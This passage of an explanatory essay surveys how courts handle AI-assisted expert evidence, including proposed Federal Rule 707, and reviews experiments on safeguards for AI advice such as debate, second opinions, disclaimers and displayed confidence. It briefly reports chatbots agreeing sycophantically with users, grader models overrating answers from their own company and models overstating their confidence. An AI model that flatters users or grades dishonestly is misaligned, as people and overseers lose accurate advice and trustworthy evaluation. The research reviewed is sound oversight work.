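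Courts have treated lawyers' prompts differently from experts' prompts. *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) describes a December 2025 ruling in a lawsuit between music publishers and Anthropic, in which the court treated prompts used in an investigation as protected work product because they reflected the lawyers' thinking. In May 2026, however, a judge in a case against Shell ordered the historian Naomi Oreskes, an expert witness, to hand over prompts she had used to narrow down Shell's documents. According to Exlitem's *Using AI for Expert Witness Work*, the judge considered the prompts part of her method.

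Will Moye, a lawyer for the Watson Grinding plaintiffs, has warned lawyers to check how their own experts work because opponents can subpoena the experts' AI prompts. Experts who expect this will word their prompts more carefully, so a log that shows nothing improper will be weak evidence that an opinion is independent.

### How judges have treated experts who use AI

Using AI does not automatically disqualify an expert. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* (2025) describes a case about an axe whose head had come off and injured a man. In 2025, a federal court in New York allowed testimony from an expert who had used ChatGPT to confirm a proposed alternative design. Using a chatbot to confirm an opinion is less worrying than asking it to write one, though confirmation from a chatbot that tends to agree with its users is weak support.

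In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 dispute over a trust in New York, an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot. The court did not find him credible, partly because he couldn't remember his prompts or explain what sources Copilot relies on, according to Super Lawyers' *How AI Evidence Is Changing Expert Testimony*. The court also tested Copilot itself, according to Meaden & Moore, by asking it on three computers what a $250,000 investment in a particular fund would have grown to between 2004 and 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and just over $951,000, a difference of about 0.3% on a question with a single right answer.

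According to Dyer, Karim and Park (2025) in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion*, penalties for AI errors in expert reports range from a mild admonishment to exclusion of the expert's opinions. Exclusion can end a case that depends on expert testimony.

### Machine output without an expert

A federal judge can apply Rule 702, the reliability test for expert testimony, when an expert relies on AI, but the rule doesn't clearly apply if nobody with expertise presents the output. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) gives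 the example of a facial recognition result presented by someone who "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

The committee's proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. A party offering machine-generated evidence without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements, including reliable methods, if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The rule would not have covered Autenrieth's report, because a human expert vouched for it.

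The committee published the proposal in August 2025, held two hearings in January 2026 and took comments until February 16. It received more than 70 written comments, according to the meeting papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Critics made several objections:

- **Timing:** a few thought there was no problem to solve yet and wanted to see how AI developed.
- **Scope:** most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad.
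- **Side effects:** Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. A rule that sets out how to do without an expert could look like an invitation to try.
- **Fit:** testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026) called for standards written specifically for machines, because Rule 702 uses the vocabulary of human experts.

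The main argument for the rule is that a party shouldn't be able to avoid a reliability test by leaving out the expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association added that parties are already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Separate standards for machines would also be odd because the same AI output would face different tests depending on whether an expert presented it.

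On May 7, the committee discussed a revised draft that covers only "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, other proof, such as validation tests with a low error rate, could be enough.

Even under this draft, an expert might satisfy the judge before trial and never appear before the jury. Jurors would then hear the machine's conclusion without seeing anyone cross-examined about it. The draft notes mention this problem and suggest that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. In most of the eyewitness experiments, general warnings like this did not help jurors tell good evidence from bad.

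### A stalled rule

The committee decided to consult technology experts in the fall before sending the revised draft out for new comments. Furman reported this to the Standing Committee, which reviews such proposals, for its June 3–4 meeting, listing Rule 707 as an information item and not asking for a vote. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Baker Botts explains that after the Standing Committee, a rule must still go to the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress.

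The committee met again in Boston on October 15. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, Lawyers for Civil Justice described the planned symposium as a chance to decide whether the rule was necessary. According to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), the meeting opened with a panel on a separate problem, AI-generated fakes, and the speakers included representatives of OpenAI and Meta.

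Rule 707 is not in force, and its prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Bellin writes that the proposal did not survive public comment, although in May the committee had kept the revised draft under study.

Bellin would use the hearsay rule instead. The rule generally bars witnesses from testifying about what another person told them, with many exceptions, and he would extend it to the output of AI systems. Furman considers the rule a poor fit because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But Bellin's approach has the practical advantage that a judge could exclude the answer the police officer got from ChatGPT by default, without first working out how reliable ChatGPT is.

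Ontario may act sooner. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and expected to have the text in November, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

### Can judges keep bad AI evidence out?

Gatekeeping has an advantage over any remedy aimed at jurors, because a report that the judge excludes can't sway them through its polish or its presenter's credentials. Jurors also don't have to understand and apply a warning.

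Having judges screen expert evidence helps only if they exclude weak evidence more often than strong evidence, and the judges in Kovera and McAuliff's study did not reliably do so.

AI evidence may be easier to judge in one respect. Under the draft notes to Rule 707, judges are to ask whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have tested it and whether someone can reproduce the output. Judges don't need scientific training to ask these questions, while spotting a confound in a study of children's memories takes more skill. The *Weber* court checked reproducibility by typing the same question into three computers.

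Those questions work best for systems that do one task repeatedly. For example, researchers can test facial recognition on thousands of faces whose identities they know. Nobody has a comparable set of industrial explosions with known shares of blame, so ChatGPT has no meaningful error rate for the question Autenrieth asked it. A judge who required an error rate would have to exclude ChatGPT's answer. That seems right, but the same requirement would also exclude many human experts.

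A judge also can't examine AI use that nobody mentions. In the Watson Grinding case, the AI use came out because a lawyer recognized the style of one document. In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council has recommended that experts disclose their use of AI, and in November 2026 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith advised them to start now.

How much disclosure helps will depend on what experts must disclose. An engineer who had a chatbot correct the grammar and one who asked it to prove his client blameless could both truthfully write, "I used AI to help prepare this report." Judges and jurors who see only that sentence may distrust both engineers equally, but they could tell the two apart if they also saw the prompts and the AI's replies.

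## Tests of courtroom safeguards on AI advice

A judge can order an expert to hand over the prompts behind a report. No judge oversees the advice a chatbot gives someone at home, but most courtroom remedies have a rough counterpart that a developer could build or a careful user could try.

| Courtroom remedy | Closest counterpart for AI advice | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing expert | A second AI argues for the other answer | Several experiments |
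| Court-appointed expert | Another AI or a person gives a separate opinion | Several experiments |
| Blinded expert | The user asks without revealing the hoped-for answer | Mostly an analogy |
| Jury instruction | A warning, a disclaimer or user training | A few experiments |
| Track record, which jurors rarely see | Displayed confidence or past accuracy | Experiments on simple tasks |

As in court, a safeguard makes people more sensitive to whether advice is right only if it lowers acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. Overall accuracy can hide whether that happens. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI model that was right 75% of the time. Half of them also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. This half accepted more of the right advice than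 the other half did (74.7% compared with 69.8%), but also more of the wrong advice (64.2% compared with 58.1%). Because most of the advice was right, their accuracy was about two points higher, though the difference was not reliable. The extra trust appeared only when the two assessments agreed, and the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

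On a yes-or-no question, rejecting right advice means giving a wrong answer. If an AI advisor is right 75% of the time, a safeguard that makes people more doubtful improves their decisions only if the share of wrong answers they accept falls more than three times as far as the share of right answers they accept. If the advisor is right 95% of the time, the share of wrong answers accepted must fall more than 19 times as far. Some people may still want a safeguard that fails this test, for example if believing a wrong answer about a drug would do far more harm than ignoring a right one.

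### Two AI systems argue and a person decides

AI researchers call their version of opposing experts "debate". Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, on the theory that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI advisor that defends an answer the researchers assign, which is correct half the time.

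In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked human judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Two AI debaters that could read the story defended different answers. In each of three rounds, both wrote up to 150 words without seeing what the other was writing. A program marked the quotations that matched the story, and the researchers told the judges to trust only those. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after hearing a single advisor and 60% without help.

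In this design, better accuracy shows sensitivity. If half the answers are right, and people accept R% of the right ones and W% of the wrong ones, their accuracy is ½R + ½(100 − W). The gap R − W is therefore 2 × accuracy − 100, which is 56 points with a single advisor and 76 with a debate.

The conditions favored debate, since the judges had weeks of practice and the researchers had kept only 21 of the original 30. Khan and his coauthors limit their conclusions to cases where debaters can show verified evidence. Without such evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer is right. Letting the judges ask questions did not make them more accurate. When judges chose wrongly, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had picked weak quotations.

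*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on a subject where people already had strong views. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, assessed claims such as that cloth masks block less than surgical masks. The judges could question the AI debaters, who could cite scientific sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after consulting a single advisor.

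The single advisor didn't help because it was about equally persuasive whether it defended the right answer or the wrong one. Agreement with the answer it defended rose from 62% to 84% when that answer was right and from 39% to 63% when it was wrong. Judges with mainstream beliefs gained most from debate relative to a single advisor, at 15 points. For skeptical judges, the advantage was about 5 points and not statistically reliable.

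The results of the newest of these experiments are less encouraging than its title suggests. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics and recruited people so that about half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate (p = .028), but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after they questioned a single advisor.

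The percentages correspond to 53 of 92 people choosing correctly after a debate and 39 of 80 after a single advisor. Chance could easily produce that difference (p between .2 and .3), and 53 of 92 is not reliably better than flipping a coin. The debate group improved partly because it started far below 50%.

Pooling several people's judgments seemed to help more. When Carro and her coauthors grouped the judges and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy. After reading a debate, people were right 63.0% of the time before they discussed it and 62.2% after they had talked for three to ten minutes. But in the mock trial about PCBs, deliberation had helped students see which expert had the better study.

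### When the AI is usually right

In all three experiments, debate widened the gap between right and wrong answers by nearly 20 points or more compared with a single advisor, although chance may explain the latest result. But the researchers made that single advisor defend the wrong answer half the time. A real chatbot gives the answer it rates best, which is usually right, so replacing that answer with two opposing arguments hides useful information.

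*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) measured this trade-off. People checked 20 claims, each written to mislead readers. Some saw ChatGPT's verdict, which was right on 78% of the claims, and its explanation. Others saw its arguments for both answers, or only Wikipedia passages. The table shows how often people chose the answer that ChatGPT's verdict supported, alongside the comparison from Rahman and colleagues.

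| Change in advice | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Gain in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: one advisor → debate | 63% → 30% | 84% → 70% | 19 points |
| Si and colleagues: one explanation → both arguments | 65% → 44% | 87% → 73% | 7 points |
| Si and colleagues: one explanation → Wikipedia passages | 65% → 46% | 87% → 79% | 11 points |

Seeing both arguments protected people from many of ChatGPT's mistakes, but it also led them to reject more of its right answers. Because ChatGPT was right so often, people would have done slightly better overall with the single explanation. Each group had only 16 people, so the 7-point gain in the gap could be due to chance.

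Some of the benefit may also disappear as models improve. About a quarter of the reasons people gave for their choices were that both arguments pointed to the same answer. This could happen because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side even when the researchers told it to. A more capable model would give readers fewer such clues.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off with 192 people and questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Everyone could question an AI model whose answers were right 75% of the time, but half first read the model's arguments for both answers. That half moved less toward the model's answer than the other group did. This looks like general skepticism, because the reduction was not reliably larger when the model was wrong (p = .48). In an unplanned analysis, people who read both arguments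 did better on the questions the model got wrong. However, their overall accuracy was 73%, not reliably higher than the other group's 69%, and their stated probabilities were less well calibrated.

Debate can also fail when the judge doesn't check the debaters' claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested this with AI judges on code and logic problems. Debate helped in three of five model pairings. It worked only if the AI critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims rather than summarizing them. In the other two pairings, the judge checked far fewer claims once a critic joined. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate. People may behave differently from AI judges, but reading an answer and one critique would also save them time compared with reading a full debate.

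### Evidence that users can check

Verified quotations may have contributed much of the benefit in the science-fiction experiment. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested sources without a debate. In its experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with AI help. Sources, unlike explanations, made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

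People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. In a study by Si and colleagues, contradictions were the most common reason people gave for correctly rejecting ChatGPT's explanations. Checking for contradictions is a sensible way to judge content, but it doesn't protect people from wrong explanations that are consistent.

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people spent an average of 2.5 minutes on a claim when they read Wikipedia passages and 1 minute when they read ChatGPT's explanation, with almost the same overall accuracy (73% and 74%). People who saw both took 2.7 minutes. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, this group was right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages, though the groups were small. So a confident verdict may make sources less effective at protecting people from the AI's errors.

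Independent research isn't always safer. In a further experiment, Recchia and colleagues had people research an AI system's long answers online. The participants became more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

### Second opinions

For AI advice, the nearest equivalent of a court-appointed expert is another person or system that has no stake in defending the first answer.

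Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had people decide whether film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI model that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some also saw another person's opinion on every review. This group accepted less of the AI's wrong advice, but also less of its right advice. They took longer and were no more accurate.

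Acceptance fell more for wrong advice than for right advice. When the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, the falls were 0.26 and 0.14 standard deviations, respectively. This suggests that people could partly tell wrong advice from right, but not well enough for second opinions to help when right advice is three times as common. A second experiment, with 516 people, had similar results whether the researchers said the second opinion came from a person or another AI.

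Lu and colleagues then let people ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked at least once accepted wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Having the option did not slow people down. This evidence is weaker because people chose whether to ask, but it suggests that offering second opinions on request may work better than showing one with every answer.

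More advisors can create pressure to agree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five AI advisors, each right 70% of the time. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend and whether someone wanted a second date. On income and dating, people made better decisions with three advisors than with one, by three or four points. Five gave no further benefit. In the income task, people with three advisors also felt less strongly that the decision was their own.

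The table shows how often people switched to the panel's answer when they had at first disagreed with most of its three advisors.

| Task | Panel's majority right: unanimous → one dissenter | Panel's majority wrong: unanimous → one dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% → 46% | 79% → 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% → 31% | 58% → 25% |
| Dating | 59% → 37% | 68% → 35% |

A single dissenter made people much less likely to follow a wrong majority, but also much less likely to accept a correction from a right one. The drop was slightly larger when the majority was right on the income task, and about 10 points larger when the majority was wrong on the other two tasks. These results mostly reflect skepticism, like the doubt that Levett and Kovera's opposing expert cast on good and bad studies alike. The researchers did not control when an advisor dissented, so the divided cases may also have been harder.

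### Are two AI systems independent?

Agreement between advisors is good evidence only if they don't tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time.

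Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, so a user who wants a second opinion is better off asking a different company's model. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so two excellent models may not give independent opinions.

The invented figures below show how much this matters. Two models each answer 80% of a set of four-choice questions correctly. In one case, their errors are independent. In the other, both are wrong on 12% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those.

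| Invented figures | Both right | Same wrong answer | Chance that a shared answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 64% | 1.3% | 2% |
| Related errors | 72% | 7.2% | 9% |

The related models agree more often, which users would find reassuring, but the answers they agree on are more than four times as likely to be wrong.

The same problem occurs with legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

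An AI used to check another can miss mistakes that both make. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake. It often overrated models from its own company the most. A checker with different information, such as a pharmacist with the patient's records, should help more than a second model with similar training.

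### Asking without revealing the hoped-for answer

A user can imitate expert blinding by asking "What does this clause allow a landlord to do?" rather than "My landlord can't do this, can he?" Starting a new conversation would also remove earlier complaints about the landlord. Both steps should give a sycophantic model less to agree with.

So far, this is mainly an analogy. Carro and colleagues did not tell their AI debaters what the judges believed, but they had no comparison group in which the debaters knew. Rahman and colleagues made that comparison, but with AI judges playing people with different beliefs. These judges were right 77.3% of the time when the debaters knew nothing about them and 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew about them. However, the researchers had assigned each debater a side, so the debaters could not simply tell the judge what the judge wanted to hear, as an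 ordinary chatbot can.

Recchia and colleagues point out that, ideally, a person judging two AI arguments would also be blind to which answer the AI favors. This would guard against automatic deference, but it has the same drawback as any debate with a well-informed AI, because it withholds the AI's preference, which is often the best clue available.

Neutral questions also don't stop people from asking again until they like the answer. The rule of one blinded expert per case is somewhat effective because a lawyer who consults five experts must pay five fees. But a chatbot user can get five answers in a minute and remember only the favorable one.

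### Warnings, disclaimers and training

Most chatbot warnings resemble a judge's general instruction that witnesses can be mistaken. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment in which every piece of advice ended with the same reminder to "verify this information" and adapt it to the problem at hand. A warning attached to every answer doesn't help users identify which ones to doubt. It can help only if it leads them to check, and if checking exposes wrong answers more often than it casts doubt on right ones.

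The paper also warns that a fixed disclaimer may lose its effect over time, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) says users can become desensitized to disclaimers. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* suggests inserting disclaimers only when errors are especially likely. That would make a warning informative, provided the developer can predict the errors.

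AI models now rarely include disclaimers in their medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% to 0.97%. When models interpreted mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

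Sharma and her coauthors want disclaimers that adapt to the clinical context of each answer, which is a better goal than restoring the old ones. The decline in disclaimers removed a reminder that the answer had not come from a doctor, but the study's figures don't show whether the old disclaimers helped anyone make a better decision. Later models may behave differently from those tested.

Training can give people more specific advice. Recchia and colleagues taught participants ways to cross-examine the AI, such as asking for particular facts first, testing each possible answer in a fresh conversation and requesting detailed reasoning. The tutorial took a median of 18 minutes, and people then spent about 7 minutes on each question. They were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI alone. Everyone received the training, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

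The totals imply that participants ended up with the AI's answer on about 82% of the questions it had originally got right and 62% of those it had got wrong. These rates are close to those for the single advisor in the COVID-19 experiment. But cross-examination sometimes worked. Participants reached the right answer despite the AI's original mistake in 72 conversations. In 40 of these, they had drawn out a contradiction or pieced together clues. In another 20, the AI had changed its answer.

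Lu and colleagues summarize other attempts to change how people use AI. Interfaces that make users think before accepting advice reduce overreliance, but can also lead people to reject more good advice. Lessons in how AI works have helped only some kinds of people. These results resemble those for New Jersey's eyewitness instruction.

### Showing how often the AI is right

Without outside help, users have trouble detecting a bad advisor. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people had some protection against false arguments only when they were confident in the right answer, which was rare. They gave just 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

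A visible record of accuracy could help people judge a chatbot's advice, but the record's value depends on what it measures. An overall score affects how much people trust every answer, which helps them choose between two chatbots but doesn't show which of a chatbot's answers to doubt. A separate record for each subject can help with that by showing where the chatbot is less reliable.

Suppose an AI advisor correctly answers 95 of 100 tax questions and 60 of 100 lease questions. A user who hasn't seen these scores accepts 90% of its answers in both subjects. After seeing the scores, the user still accepts 90% of the tax answers but only 50% of the lease answers, and can't tell right answers from wrong ones within either subject. Acceptance of wrong answers falls from 90% to 54%, while acceptance of right ones falls only to 75%. This invented example shows how an advisor's track record can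 make users sensitive to accuracy even if they understand nothing about tax or leases. The revised draft of Rule 707 would similarly let judges consider a system's tested error rate.

Displayed confidence can also distinguish one answer from another. Lu and colleagues cite research suggesting that a simple confidence indicator may help people judge when to rely on AI. But knowing when to trust an AI doesn't always lead to better decisions. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, well-matched wording did not improve people's own choices. Players in Li and Steyvers' dot game did make better decisions, with the help of feedback after every round.

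The difference may lie in what people can do with a warning. In the dot game, a player who doubted the AI could bet against it. Someone who learns that a chatbot is unsure about a drug interaction still doesn't know whether the drugs are safe together. The practical benefit is knowing when to call a pharmacist, and an experiment that only scores multiple-choice answers would miss it.

The displayed confidence figure must also be accurate, and asking the model for its confidence is an unreliable way to get one. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) had copies of the same model debate each other and estimate their chances of winning. Because the copies were identical, each had a 50% chance, but their estimates were too high. A developer should instead compare stated confidence with actual results on questions whose answers are known, and repeat the test after each update. Otherwise,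 an inflated figure can make a wrong answer more convincing, as a steady voice can for a mistaken expert.
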